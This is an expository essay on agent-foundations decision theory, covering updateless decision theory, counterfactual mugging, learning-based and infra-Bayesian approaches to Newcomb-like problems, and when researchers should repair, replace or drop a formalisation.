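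A different danger of a broad prior is that rewards in other possible worlds can change what the agent does in this one. Suppose the agent initially thought it might live in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like Omega's. If the prior probability of Lizard World is one half, a reward of more than $4,950 is enough to make a UDT agent on Earth refuse Omega. If the probability is one in a thousand, the reward has to be about $4.9 million. A commenter replied that any agent might have odd beliefs, such as that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that an ordinary agent can at least lower the probability of such beliefs as evidence comes in. A UDT agent keeps using its original probabilities, even after it sees that it isn't in Lizard World.

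### Problems that UDT has not solved

Demski still defends UDT but conceded in 2026 that its need for a prior is a real drawback. UDT identifies the best procedure for any one calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because the agent must supply its own prior. EDT needs only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, and CDT needs only those beliefs and causal information. Demski leaves open what a prior is in real life and which mathematical truths it should include.

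Wei Dai, who first described UDT, gives a longer list of difficulties in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*:

- People seem to care specially about themselves and the present. Agents with such values would want to change them, and UDT avoids the difficulty by assuming that agents do not have them.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before they have thought much, and it is unclear how to make an agent updateless about mathematics.
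- UDT treats disputes about one's place among observers as differences in preference, but it is unclear whether this is right or where the preferences come from.
- In a population made up mostly of UDT agents, a few CDT agents can do better than the rest.
- Game theory becomes more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that agents can read their own code, which humans cannot do, so it is unclear how humans should reason about correlations between their choices and other people's.
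- Nobody has settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether any definition leads to sensible choices.

In the population problem, suppose that 90% of agents use UDT and cooperate with strangers, the rest use CDT and defect, and no agent can tell which kind its partner is. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a UDT agent receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and a CDT agent receives (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 1) = 2.8.

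Wei Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these problems before turning to other work, and was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. On this view, MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers if it had presented UDT and its relatives as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. The digit problem seems to fit the first description. UDT gives a simple answer once the agent has a prior, but it makes the choice of prior matter in cases where CDT and EDT agents could ignore it.

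### Revising the prior without updating on everything

Open-minded updatelessness is the proposal that an agent should sometimes revise its prior but should not fully update on its evidence. Macé, Clifton and Kollin apply it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) to agents that discover a possibility they had never considered. Such an agent asks what prior it should have had from the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

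The example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A crash costs Alice 10, and swerving while the other driver keeps going costs her 1. The other driver can predict her policy, so she decides never to swerve and expects the other driver to give way. The other driver keeps going, and Alice realises for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. Let p be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to meeting such a driver. Never swerving has an expected value of −10p, and swerving has a value of −1, so she should swerve if p is above 10%. She revises her prior to include the new possibility, but she does not count the driver's failure to swerve as evidence for raising p.

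Because of this openness, a normal driver who foresees Alice's change of mind can keep going on purpose and make her swerve. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept this risk, because an agent that never revises its prior can ignore something important.

Macé and colleagues' method would help an agent that had never imagined Omega's game. It does not determine whether to pay on a digit of π, because the agent had already considered both parities, and they leave priors over mathematics open. In a 2024 post, Demski suggests that agents should also learn which prior is right. For example, an agent might eventually update on each old fact, and so stop paying Omega for the same digit. Demski does not firmly endorse that rule, which would give an agent a reason to rewrite itself so that it never updated.

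Demski also suggests treating the choice as a bargain between the different possibilities. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will make five offers on the same coin. Demski chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two outcomes. Paying twice gives $20,500 × $300 = 6,150,000, slightly more than the 6,100,000 from paying three times, so the agent pays twice and then stops. *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops the idea by taking what an ordinary updating agent would do as the baseline and maximising the product of each hypothesis's gains over it.

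Even with bargaining, someone has to choose how to divide the prior over the digit into hypotheses. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under "even" and gains nothing, so there is no deal and the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis gives each a probability of one half, paying gains $4,950 in expectation under that hypothesis, so the agent pays.

### Whose ignorance counts

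Nesov's variant is ill-posed because it does not specify how much mathematics the prior includes or how Omega decides what the agent would have done. Specifying both makes it a sound question. There is no need to discard the problem because the 10,000th digit of π cannot be odd, since the version where Omega predicts early does not require anyone to imagine a different π.

The prior can come from a designer who has to write the agent before anyone can calculate the digit. That designer's uncertainty gives a q of one half, so the agent should pay. The prior can also come from a random process that picks the position of the digit. On this approach, the agent should refuse an offer that depends on whether 0 is even, because no designer was ever in doubt about that.

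Neither source is available to a person who already knows the digit when Omega first appears. They have no designer whose ignorance they must respect, and can reasonably refuse. An agent that keeps thinking has too many possible priors, one from each earlier stage of its reasoning. Demski said in 2017 that it would be surprising to find a principled way to choose the stage, but also surprising if there were nothing formal to say about it.

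## Replacing a single choice with a learning problem

An agent deciding whether to pay Omega for a digit of π could have many different priors, and the puzzle doesn't specify how it acquired any of them. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks most decision theory has a similar gap. In a comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy objected that decision theorists separate learning about the world from choosing what to do in it, then ignore the learning and give the agent a finished model, such as a causal diagram. Kosoy argues that a type of model has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that type. Calibration only partly replaces such a method, because it requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate without specifying how the agent acquired them.

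Leong replied that one can use a model that separates the two tasks without believing they are separate. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, and its formula for the volume of a sphere is useful even if this is false. This defence is fair where the approximation works. In Newcomb's problem, however, CDT and EDT disagree about which model the agent should use, so it is reasonable to ask what the agent could have learned.

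### What an agent can learn from repeated rounds

A reinforcement learner tries actions, records the rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earn the most. If it plays Newcomb's problem many times and Omega predicts each choice accurately, it will find that taking one box yields far more money on average than taking both, so it learns to take one box. Kosoy notes that such a learner resembles a CDT agent, since it treats its actions as causes of what it observes next. But it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. A two-boxer would call this belief false, but nothing in the learner's experience contradicts it.

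XOR blackmail, in which a predictor's letter links payment to the absence of termites, needs a more careful learner. Kosoy proposes incomplete models, which predict some things and leave others open. The agent judges each model by the payoff it could guarantee itself if the model were true. Suppose termites appear in 1% of rounds and cost $1,000,000. One model predicts only that termites appear at this rate, regardless of which letters arrive or what the agent pays. Under this model, an agent that never pays can limit its average loss to $10,000 a round. In another model, paying when a letter arrives prevents termites. Experience never contradicts this model either, but the letter might not arrive, so the model guarantees nothing better than a loss of $1,000,000. The agent therefore acts on the first model and refuses to pay.

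In 2019 Kosoy did not think this method could handle counterfactual mugging. Kosoy saw no way for the agent to learn that its winnings on heads depend on what it would do on tails. If the agent can commit publicly before each toss, it can learn this, because it will earn more on average in the rounds where it commits to paying.

### Bad commitments and last rounds

Demski agreed that learning and choosing belong together, but worried that an agent might make a foolish commitment before it knew much and be stuck with it forever. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire, and doubted that every sophisticated agent needs to solve counterfactual mugging. Demski still hoped for a version without an arbitrary time limit.

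Demski and Kosoy argued for longer about a predictor that has less computing power than the agent and learns from its past choices. In the simplest case, Omega expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box now costs the agent $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box next time. If a dollar in the next round is worth d dollars to the agent now, one-boxing is better when d is above 0.001. An agent with d below 0.001 takes both boxes. Demski pointed out that this agent would still prefer to be a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy replied that the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later, so taking both boxes is right for it.

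Demski then considered an agent that expects never to meet another predictor. It has no future winnings to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agent also gains nothing by one-boxing in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But if the predictor can read the agent's code before they meet, an agent that would take one box does better from the start.

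Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. If the agent had met many such predictors, it would already have learned to take one box. Demski suggested that the agent could practise on smaller problems while it deliberates. It might learn to decide early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched a learner that discovers a rule: the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and the agent avoids calculations too long for the predictor to repeat. This is a concession to people who care about one-shot problems, since the agent's experience can now include cases it has only imagined.

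### Trying the other bill

In the five-and-ten problem, a false belief about the $10 bill can survive because the agent never takes that bill. Forced exploration makes it take each bill sometimes. Suppose the agent initially believes that the $10 bill will bring it nothing, but takes the bill it considers worse in a random 5% of rounds. In the first 100 rounds it takes the $10 about five times, receives $10 each time, and learns that it was wrong. From then on it averages

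(0.95 × $10) + (0.05 × $5) = $9.75 a round.

The missing 25 cents is the cost of continued exploration. The agent can reduce this cost by exploring less and less often. If it explores in round n with probability 1/n, it will explore an average of seven or eight times in the first 1,000 rounds. It never stops exploring altogether, but the average cost per round shrinks towards zero.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, it can treat exploration rounds as a separate case. It might conclude that the $10 bill is worth $10 in those rounds and nothing in ordinary ones. No evidence would correct the second belief, because the agent would always take the $5 in ordinary rounds. One way to keep exploration unpredictable is to make the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The chicken rule works similarly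 for agents that reason by proof.

An agent can learn the wrong policy even when its exploration is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who would not steal. Suppose a shift pays $100, a theft brings in another $500, and the interviewer tolerates a program that steals in up to 5% of shifts. An otherwise honest agent that explores by stealing in 5% of shifts will record $100 for honest shifts and $600 for shifts in which it steals. If it concludes that stealing earns more and starts stealing regularly, the interviewer will no longer hire it. Its records were accurate, but they covered only occasional theft by a generally honest agent.

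The same difficulty limits Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will take one box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that responds to the agent's policy, including its probabilities. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that Omega fills the opaque box with probability p. In their example, the average payoffs are:

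- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10, but for any fixed p, taking both looks better by 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind keeps exploring and increasingly favours the action with the best record, it can settle only on a policy whose actions all look best when it follows that policy. Here that means taking both boxes and earning 5. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city half the time, so a learner that nearly always takes its current favourite never settles.

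Kosoy's claim holds if Omega predicts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in ways Omega fails to foresee. Repeating the problem therefore doesn't remove the need to specify what Omega predicts.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for learners that doesn't require random exploration. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems, with rewards between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates its own reward. Its behaviour has to meet two conditions:

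- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so even one with an empty budget eventually gets another chance.

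For the two bills, let $10 count as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5:

| Recommendation | Promise | Gain or loss after winning with a full bid |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 | 1 | 0 |
| Take the $5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take the $5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last hypothesis loses money each time it wins, so it can rarely afford to bid high. The first always keeps its promise, so the agent can estimate less than 1 only finitely many times. Since the agent must not overestimate in the long run, it has to take the $10 in nearly every round. A hypothesis that is pessimistic about the $10 bill cannot prevent this, because it can only bid low. This is an advantage over the logical inductor described earlier, where a rich trader could bet against the $10 bill and keep the agent from ever taking it.

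Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these agents exist and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they test. If some option reliably gives at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. It therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent also learns to treat unpredictable mathematical facts as chance events. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If no feasible calculation predicts the digits, it learns to take the 0.6.

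The standard also gives an answer where perfect self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and a second would give 1 if the agent's program takes the first option but gives 0 if it takes the second. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option. The learning agent learns to take the first option because it gets 0 whenever it tries the second. The theory does not assign a reward to an option the agent does not take.

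Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. They can also end up arbitrarily close to mutual defection. The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent that meets the standard can still choose badly for the first million rounds.

Many learning theorists instead try to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it could have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lead an agent to earn less when a predictor is involved. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box pays 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is again the probability of taking one box, and both boxes pay 0.25p more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because both boxes would have paid 1. An agent that always takes both has no regret but earns only 0.25.

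### Guarantees against the worst case

Kosoy keeps the idea of regret but measures it against a different standard. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy has developed with others, turns incomplete models into precise hypotheses. A hypothesis h assigns to each action x a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set, without specifying how likely each distribution is. The value of an action is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set:

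v(x) = min E[reward], over all distributions in h(x).

The best action is the one with the highest value, V. If hypothesis h is true, the regret after T rounds is T × V minus the agent's expected total reward. To avoid regret, the agent has to do as well as someone who knew h was true but had to prepare for the worst case h allowed.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on this regret for repeated choices among a fixed set of actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also considers problems with several steps. In one class of these problems, a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation, sets a minimum for what that action should achieve, and leaves the results of other actions unspecified, much like a bidder's promise in the auction. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case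 in which an efficient program can keep regret roughly proportional to √T. With 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so probably no efficient program can solve them.

Predictor problems need a further device. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes Omega's prediction in the state of the world and leaves it completely open at the start of each round. If the agent acts against the prediction, that course of events is contradictory and its probability vanishes. The agent then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. For counterfactual mugging, let winning $10,000 count as a loss of 0, paying $100 as 1, and receiving nothing as 0.99:

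| Policy | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Refusing has a value of zero because an agent that refuses contradicts the prediction "pay" whenever Omega asks for money, which leaves only the cases in which it receives $10,000. The worst case for each policy is therefore the one where Omega predicted correctly, so the agent pays. The same method recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay in XOR blackmail. An agent that has the right model among its hypotheses and achieves low regret over many rounds must converge on these choices.

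The full-box version of transparent Newcomb suggests that the modeller does not simply put the answer in by hand by assigning no loss to contradictions. Suppose an agent is willing to leave the small box when it sees that the large one is full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, the large box is empty and the agent never gets to contradict the prediction. The worst case is then an empty box, whatever the agent would have done with a full one. If Omega mistakenly fills the box in 1% of these rounds, the agent sometimes does contradict the prediction, and the probability of an unbroken series of wrong predictions falls below 1% after 500 rounds. Over enough rounds, the agent can therefore expect to do well by leaving the small box.

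Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In a Newcomb problem with $1 in a transparent box and $10 or nothing in an opaque one, the agent takes only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The predictor reads the agent's policy, as in Bell and colleagues' example, but this agent avoids the trap in that example because it compares whole policies. The experiment shows that the decision rule works. However, it repeats the practice that Kosoy criticised, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn.

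Their infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another experiment, which had no predictor. It chose between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually gave a higher reward could also make it lose 1,000. It was compared with an ordinary Bayesian agent that initially assumed only 1% of worlds were risky. When 99% were risky, the Bayesian agent had a median regret of 610, compared with 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when the 1% assumption was correct, the Bayesian agent's median regret was 0.4, compared with 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

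Agents that learn about each other are still difficult to handle. A learner that does well against every strategy in some class may not itself belong to that class. If two such learners meet, at least one faces an opponent that its assumptions exclude. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a broad, natural class that contains its own learner is an open problem, despite some recent progress. Incomplete hypotheses may help, because they do not have to describe the opponent fully.

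### What happens to one-shot choices

The learning approach gives good answers to the five-and-ten problem, XOR blackmail and many versions of Newcomb's problem. It also exposes details that the one-shot versions leave out, such as whether Omega predicts an act or a policy and how much the agent cares about later rounds. But it doesn't help with a single unfamiliar digit of π, and in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory it is meaningless to ask what reward an untaken option would have given. Learning also works poorly when Omega is infallible in the full-box version, since an agent might never see the evidence it needs.

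People who care about one-shot choices should accept part of this. Someone who meets Omega once may know its record with other people, and can treat their own choice as the next in that series. But the choice also belongs to the series of all choices between boxes that someone has already filled, and in most of those, taking both is better. The learning theorems do not determine which series is relevant, just as UDT does not determine the prior.

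A one-shot question can be meaningful even if the agent could not have learned the answer by trial and error. Some decisions are irreversible, and an agent may face them before it has had any relevant practice. A designer can also give an agent accurate beliefs about a predictor it will meet only once. It then makes sense to ask what the agent should do, even though a long-run guarantee will not help it decide.

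## Deciding when to drop a formalisation

A question can be useless for one purpose and still make sense. For example, a learning agent can choose well without a theory of what rewards its untaken options would have given, and some researchers would conclude that nobody needs to ask about those rewards. Before dropping a question, or the mathematics meant to capture it, a researcher needs a way to tell whether the question doesn't make sense or is just not needed for the purpose at hand.

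### What it takes to dissolve a question

In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that proving a question meaningless does not fully resolve it. His example is whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can argue about this while expecting exactly the same vibrations in the air and the same absence of listeners. Their argument is pointless, but we still need to explain why sensible people have it.

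Yudkowsky pictures the brain as a network in which a central unit for "sound" is connected to units for observable features. The central unit may still be undecided when every observable feature is known, so the person feels that there is something left to find out. Yudkowsky wants an account that goes through the reasoning behind this mistake step by step, in pieces that are not themselves confusing. Suggesting that our ancestors lost status by giving up arguments would not be enough, because that offers only a motive for the mistake. Any lingering sense of an unanswered question is a sign that the account has failed, but the absence of that feeling proves little, since a good refutation can also be very satisfying.

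The criticism of the smoking lesion comes close to this standard. It shows that the agent's beliefs are false and explains why readers accept them. In ordinary life, smokers and non-smokers differ in their cravings and in how they make decisions, so statistics about other people are usually informative. Calling counterfactuals subjective falls short, because it does not explain why the formal agent takes the $5 and people don't.

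The standard is too demanding as a test of when to stop looking for an answer. Once someone has proved that no program can assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, researchers should stop looking for one, even if they can't explain why it seemed possible. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he accepts that a person can know a claim is false and still admit there is more to investigate. The explanation matters more when someone proposes to abandon the whole subject, because a better question may need to preserve whatever made the original one attractive.

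### What an exact replacement should keep

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also be exact, fruitful (it leads to general laws or theorems) and as simple as the other requirements allow. For example, people used to count whales as fish, but the zoologist's concept of fish excludes them. Zoologists accepted this loss of similarity because they can say much more about the narrower group. Carnap added that, because the old concept is vague, one cannot strictly ask whether its replacement is correct, only whether it is satisfactory.

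Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck (2017) see a tension between similarity and fruitfulness, which they call the paradox of adequate formalisation. We learn nothing new from a formal concept that matches the informal one perfectly, but a concept different enough to teach us something can be criticised for changing the subject. They discuss simple statistical formulas that look nothing like expert reasoning but predict outcomes more reliably than experts do. This difference from expert reasoning is harmless if the aim is to predict well.

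A mismatch with the informal idea therefore justifies dropping a formalisation only if the lost part was the reason for formalising the idea. Logical induction does not guarantee certainty about theorems on any given day, but it does in the limit, and it has many other desirable properties. The "if" statements used by the five-and-ten agent are exact and simple, and they give the right payoff for the bill it takes. But they allow any payoff for the other bill, and the agent needed a counterfactual only for that bill.

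Adam Shimi, who came to AI alignment from theoretical computer science, described in 2021 how researchers can miss such a loss. Their informal arguments keep failing, so they hurry to write down a definition and study that instead. Working with mathematics is a relief, and they can easily forget to check whether the definition still fits the original idea. Shimi admitted doing this with a definition of goal-directedness until John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed it out.

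Shimi also thinks mathematicians tend to judge these definitions by the wrong standards. A definition can be useful even if it is inelegant, uses only undergraduate mathematics and applies to no more cases than the researcher needs. Shimi allows that infra-Bayesianism might be an exception, since it uses more advanced mathematics. Researchers trained in philosophy or the social sciences may need the opposite advice, because they are more likely to formalise too little.

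Shimi holds that clarifying an idea always serves some application, even if only curiosity, and that the aim is to find the version that helps with that application. This favours modest repairs, such as Leong's proposal to describe an agent by its output for each input. The proposal works when Omega only needs to know how a program would respond to a message, though it does not explain every counterfactual.

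### Three unlike cases

Wentworth recommends formalising an idea for one use at a time, because each use makes different constraints easy to see. The researcher then tries to apply those constraints to the other uses and unify the results. Wentworth generally expects to need at least three uses to clarify a concept, and chooses ones that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing.

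The method of replacing an agent with a program that acts differently shows why one case is not enough to judge a formalisation. It handles the five-and-ten problem well, but it recommends defecting against an identical program because it lacks a rule about copies. Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π involves a kind of counterfactual the method was never designed to handle, since the question is what would follow if the digit had been odd, and changing the agent doesn't change the digit.

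Alex Altair, an independent researcher, does something similar for optimisation, which roughly means steering a system into a small range of states. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) lists examples for testing any definition, including biological evolution, humans, a gas at equilibrium, a ball rolling down a hill and a cap that keeps water in a bottle. A ball that starts anywhere on the slopes of a valley ends up at the bottom, which is a small range of states, so either the ball counts as an optimiser or the rough definition needs something more.

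The number three is a rule of thumb, and researchers may learn less from three similar cases than from two very different ones. They also risk assuming, without showing it, that the cases involve the same thing. If three attempts at a definition work separately but nobody can combine them, researchers may have found three concepts where they expected one.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Another way to test a formalisation is to alternate between defending and attacking it. Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) adapts a method for this from work on AI safety. A builder makes a proposal and argues for it from stated assumptions. A breaker then looks for a case in which the assumptions hold but the conclusion fails, or a plausible case in which an assumption is false. Demski treats this as cooperation, in which a helpful counterexample rules out many similar proposals at once.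 For example, a self-referential sentence rules out every computable rule that is supposed to be certain of all theorems. When the breaker can find only small technical objections, the proposal is probably worth making more precise.

One can tell the history of the five-and-ten problem this way. A breaker counters the proof-based agent with a spurious proof, then counters the chicken rule with Troll Bridge. Each exchange reveals something about the proposal, but not how much the failure matters.

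A commenter raised a more general version of this concern, that researchers who treat every speculative danger as fatal can end up searching a tiny, contorted part of the solution space and lose touch with the real problem. Demski replied that the builder may answer a counterexample by arguing that it is unlikely, and that researchers can return to an abandoned proposal if the alternatives turn out worse. Demski was inclined to blame any bias on how people apply the method. That defends the method in principle, but the bias is likely to be common because people remember counterexamples more easily than arguments that those counterexamples hardly matter.

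Demski also gives an example of a formalisation that is useful despite breaking down. Wentworth hopes to find concepts that hold up however hard an AI system optimises for them. Demski prefers to include designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best-looking tenth of the actions in some ordinary range, rather than always choosing the best-looking one. If 0.1% of the ordinary actions would be disastrous, at most 1% of that tenth can be. The guarantee weakens as the fraction shrinks, so the theory itself shows how much optimisation is too much. By the same reasoning, Troll Bridge is a good reason not to treat the chicken rule as a complete theory of choice, but researchers can still use the rule where there is no troll.

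### Repairing, replacing and dropping

Some of this advice is based on proofs and some only on experience. In the table, repairing means keeping the basic idea, replacing means looking for a new formalisation of the same question, and dropping means giving up on the question.

| What the researcher finds | What to do | Example | How firm the advice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ways of completing the statement give different answers | Repair it by adding the missing detail | The prior in counterfactual mugging | Firm |
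| The requirements contradict one another | Replace at least one of them | Certainty of every theorem | As firm as the proof |
| A simple case gives a plainly wrong answer | Repair the program or definition | The agent that takes the $5 | Firm if everyone agrees on the right answer |
| Every repair fails in some new case | Look for a replacement | The chicken rule and Troll Bridge | Rule of thumb |
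| The definition works only in the case that inspired it | Look for a replacement | Replacing one of two identical programs | Rule of thumb |
| Nobody can say what the answer would be used for | Put the question aside | Counterfactual mugging on whether 0 is even | Rule of thumb |
| One account explains both the defect and the question's appeal | Drop the question | The smoking lesion as a test of which theory does better | As firm as the explanation |

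A long series of repairs is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because ordinary progress can look the same. One test is whether a repair also helps with problems it was not designed for, as the chicken rule did with Newcomb's problem. If each repair handles only the latest counterexample, the basic idea is probably wrong.

Even the firm signs leave a choice to make, since a contradiction between requirements doesn't show which one to give up.

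### Why study agents that nobody could build

Many of the field's models could never run on a real computer. AIXI is uncomputable, and logical induction is far too slow to use. If impracticality were a reason to drop a formalisation, researchers would have to drop most of the field's models.

Demski and Garrabrant defend impractical models near the end of *Embedded Agency*. They worry that our basic concepts of agency stop working when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Developers who rely on those concepts to build powerful systems may not understand what they have built. On this view, an impractical model is useful if it shows where a concept fails. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect anyone to write future AI systems in formal logic, or those systems to fail because they are too Bayesian.

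MIRI has called this kind of work deconfusion. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares defines it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example is infinity. At age ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0.

Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets removes the difficulty. Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members. Adding eight members to the set of whole numbers leaves its size unchanged, because the new members pair with 1 to 8 and each old number n pairs with n + 8. Removing infinitely many members can leave eight, none or infinitely many, depending on which ones go, so subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. The subtraction seems sensible because subtracting finite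 numbers always gives a single answer. This account meets Yudkowsky's standard because it explains both what is wrong with the subtraction and why it seems sensible. It required a new theory, which somebody who had dismissed all talk of infinity as nonsense would not have found.

Soares also cites Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. Such examples show that confused ideas can become good theories, but not how often, because history books leave out the confused ideas that led nowhere. Soares admitted that, for the time being, people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

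The lack of demonstrations makes it hard to know when to stop. A commenter on Altair's agenda asked how anyone would know whether the work was making real progress. Another replied that Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 but needed about ten years to turn it into a theory, and warned that demanding quick feedback could push researchers towards easy questions. That is a reason for patience, but it does not help distinguish a researcher who will eventually produce a theory from one who will still be confused after ten years.

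### Does rationality have a simple theory?

Some people doubt that these questions will ever have precise answers. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared momentum, which obeys exact equations, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and environment. Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence resembles momentum, but he suspected that intelligence is more like fitness.

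Demski replied that many people doing this research, Demski included, also think rationality is more like fitness, but that biologists still wanted a theory of evolution even though fitness is a messy concept. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, was not convinced. Engineers can build on physics because its predictions are precise, but Shah struggled to name a practical benefit of understanding what makes organisms fit. Shah thought the case for MIRI's research required that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this will help them understand the AI systems they build, and that it will do so in time. Shah accepted the first claim, partly accepted the second and rejected the third.

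Vanessa Kosoy defended the search for a simple theory of intelligence, arguing that it would describe all possible minds, and that a messy human brain is only one of them. Kosoy compared the subject to cryptography, which someone in the 1960s might have called too messy for theory to help much. Cryptographers have since reduced the security of many systems to a few well-studied mathematical conjectures. The comparison shows that a practical craft can acquire a theory nobody would have expected, but it doesn't show that the study of intelligence will.

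In a later exchange with Demski, Ngo argued that a concept can work well in ordinary cases but become incoherent when extended too far. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness", perhaps that of an organism with infinitely many offspring, may mean nothing. Ngo worried that perfect rationality is similar, so that studying it would reveal little about real minds. Demski answered that agent foundations inherited the idea from Bayesian decision theory and that its researchers mostly try to break it down.

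The work on mathematical reasoning gives some support to both of Ngo's worries. Some ideals of perfect reasoning do contradict each other, as Ngo feared, but finding the contradiction led researchers to better requirements. Ngo's other worry is stronger, because logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run.

One participant later concluded that the disagreement over whether rationality was too vague to formalise came partly from different readings of the word "realism". Shah had taken the sceptical position to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as precise as a theory of liberalism, while Demski had taken it to mean that the theory would be like population genetics, which uses a lot of mathematics.

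### Whether the work needs experiments

The argument resumed in August 2025 with Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Altair tries to understand something in the real world, as a scientist does, but works by thinking, choosing definitions and proving theorems. Altair could not think of an experiment that would help. The information is already available, on this view, and what researchers lack is an understanding of it. Altair also said that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon in question and that sufficiently powerful agents would be too dangerous to test. (That argument weakens as existing systems become more capable.)

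The model for this approach was computer science, in which Alan Turing worked out what computation is without running experiments. Turing's 1936 paper addressed a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement in logic, and the practical work came later. Two commenters pointed this out after Altair suggested that Turing's purpose had been to build better computers. The correction makes the example more relevant here, because nobody could prove that no such procedure existed without first formalising the informal idea of a procedure. Mathematicians trusted Turing's definition partly because other people's very different definitions turned out to allow the same calculations, whereas the rival accounts of counterfactuals in agent foundations disagree even on simple cases.

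In a reply to the post, an anonymous critic argued that experiments are needed to show that a mathematical framework describes anything real. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Researchers can test their theories on humans and current AI systems, and a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about future machines. The critic also thought computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition.

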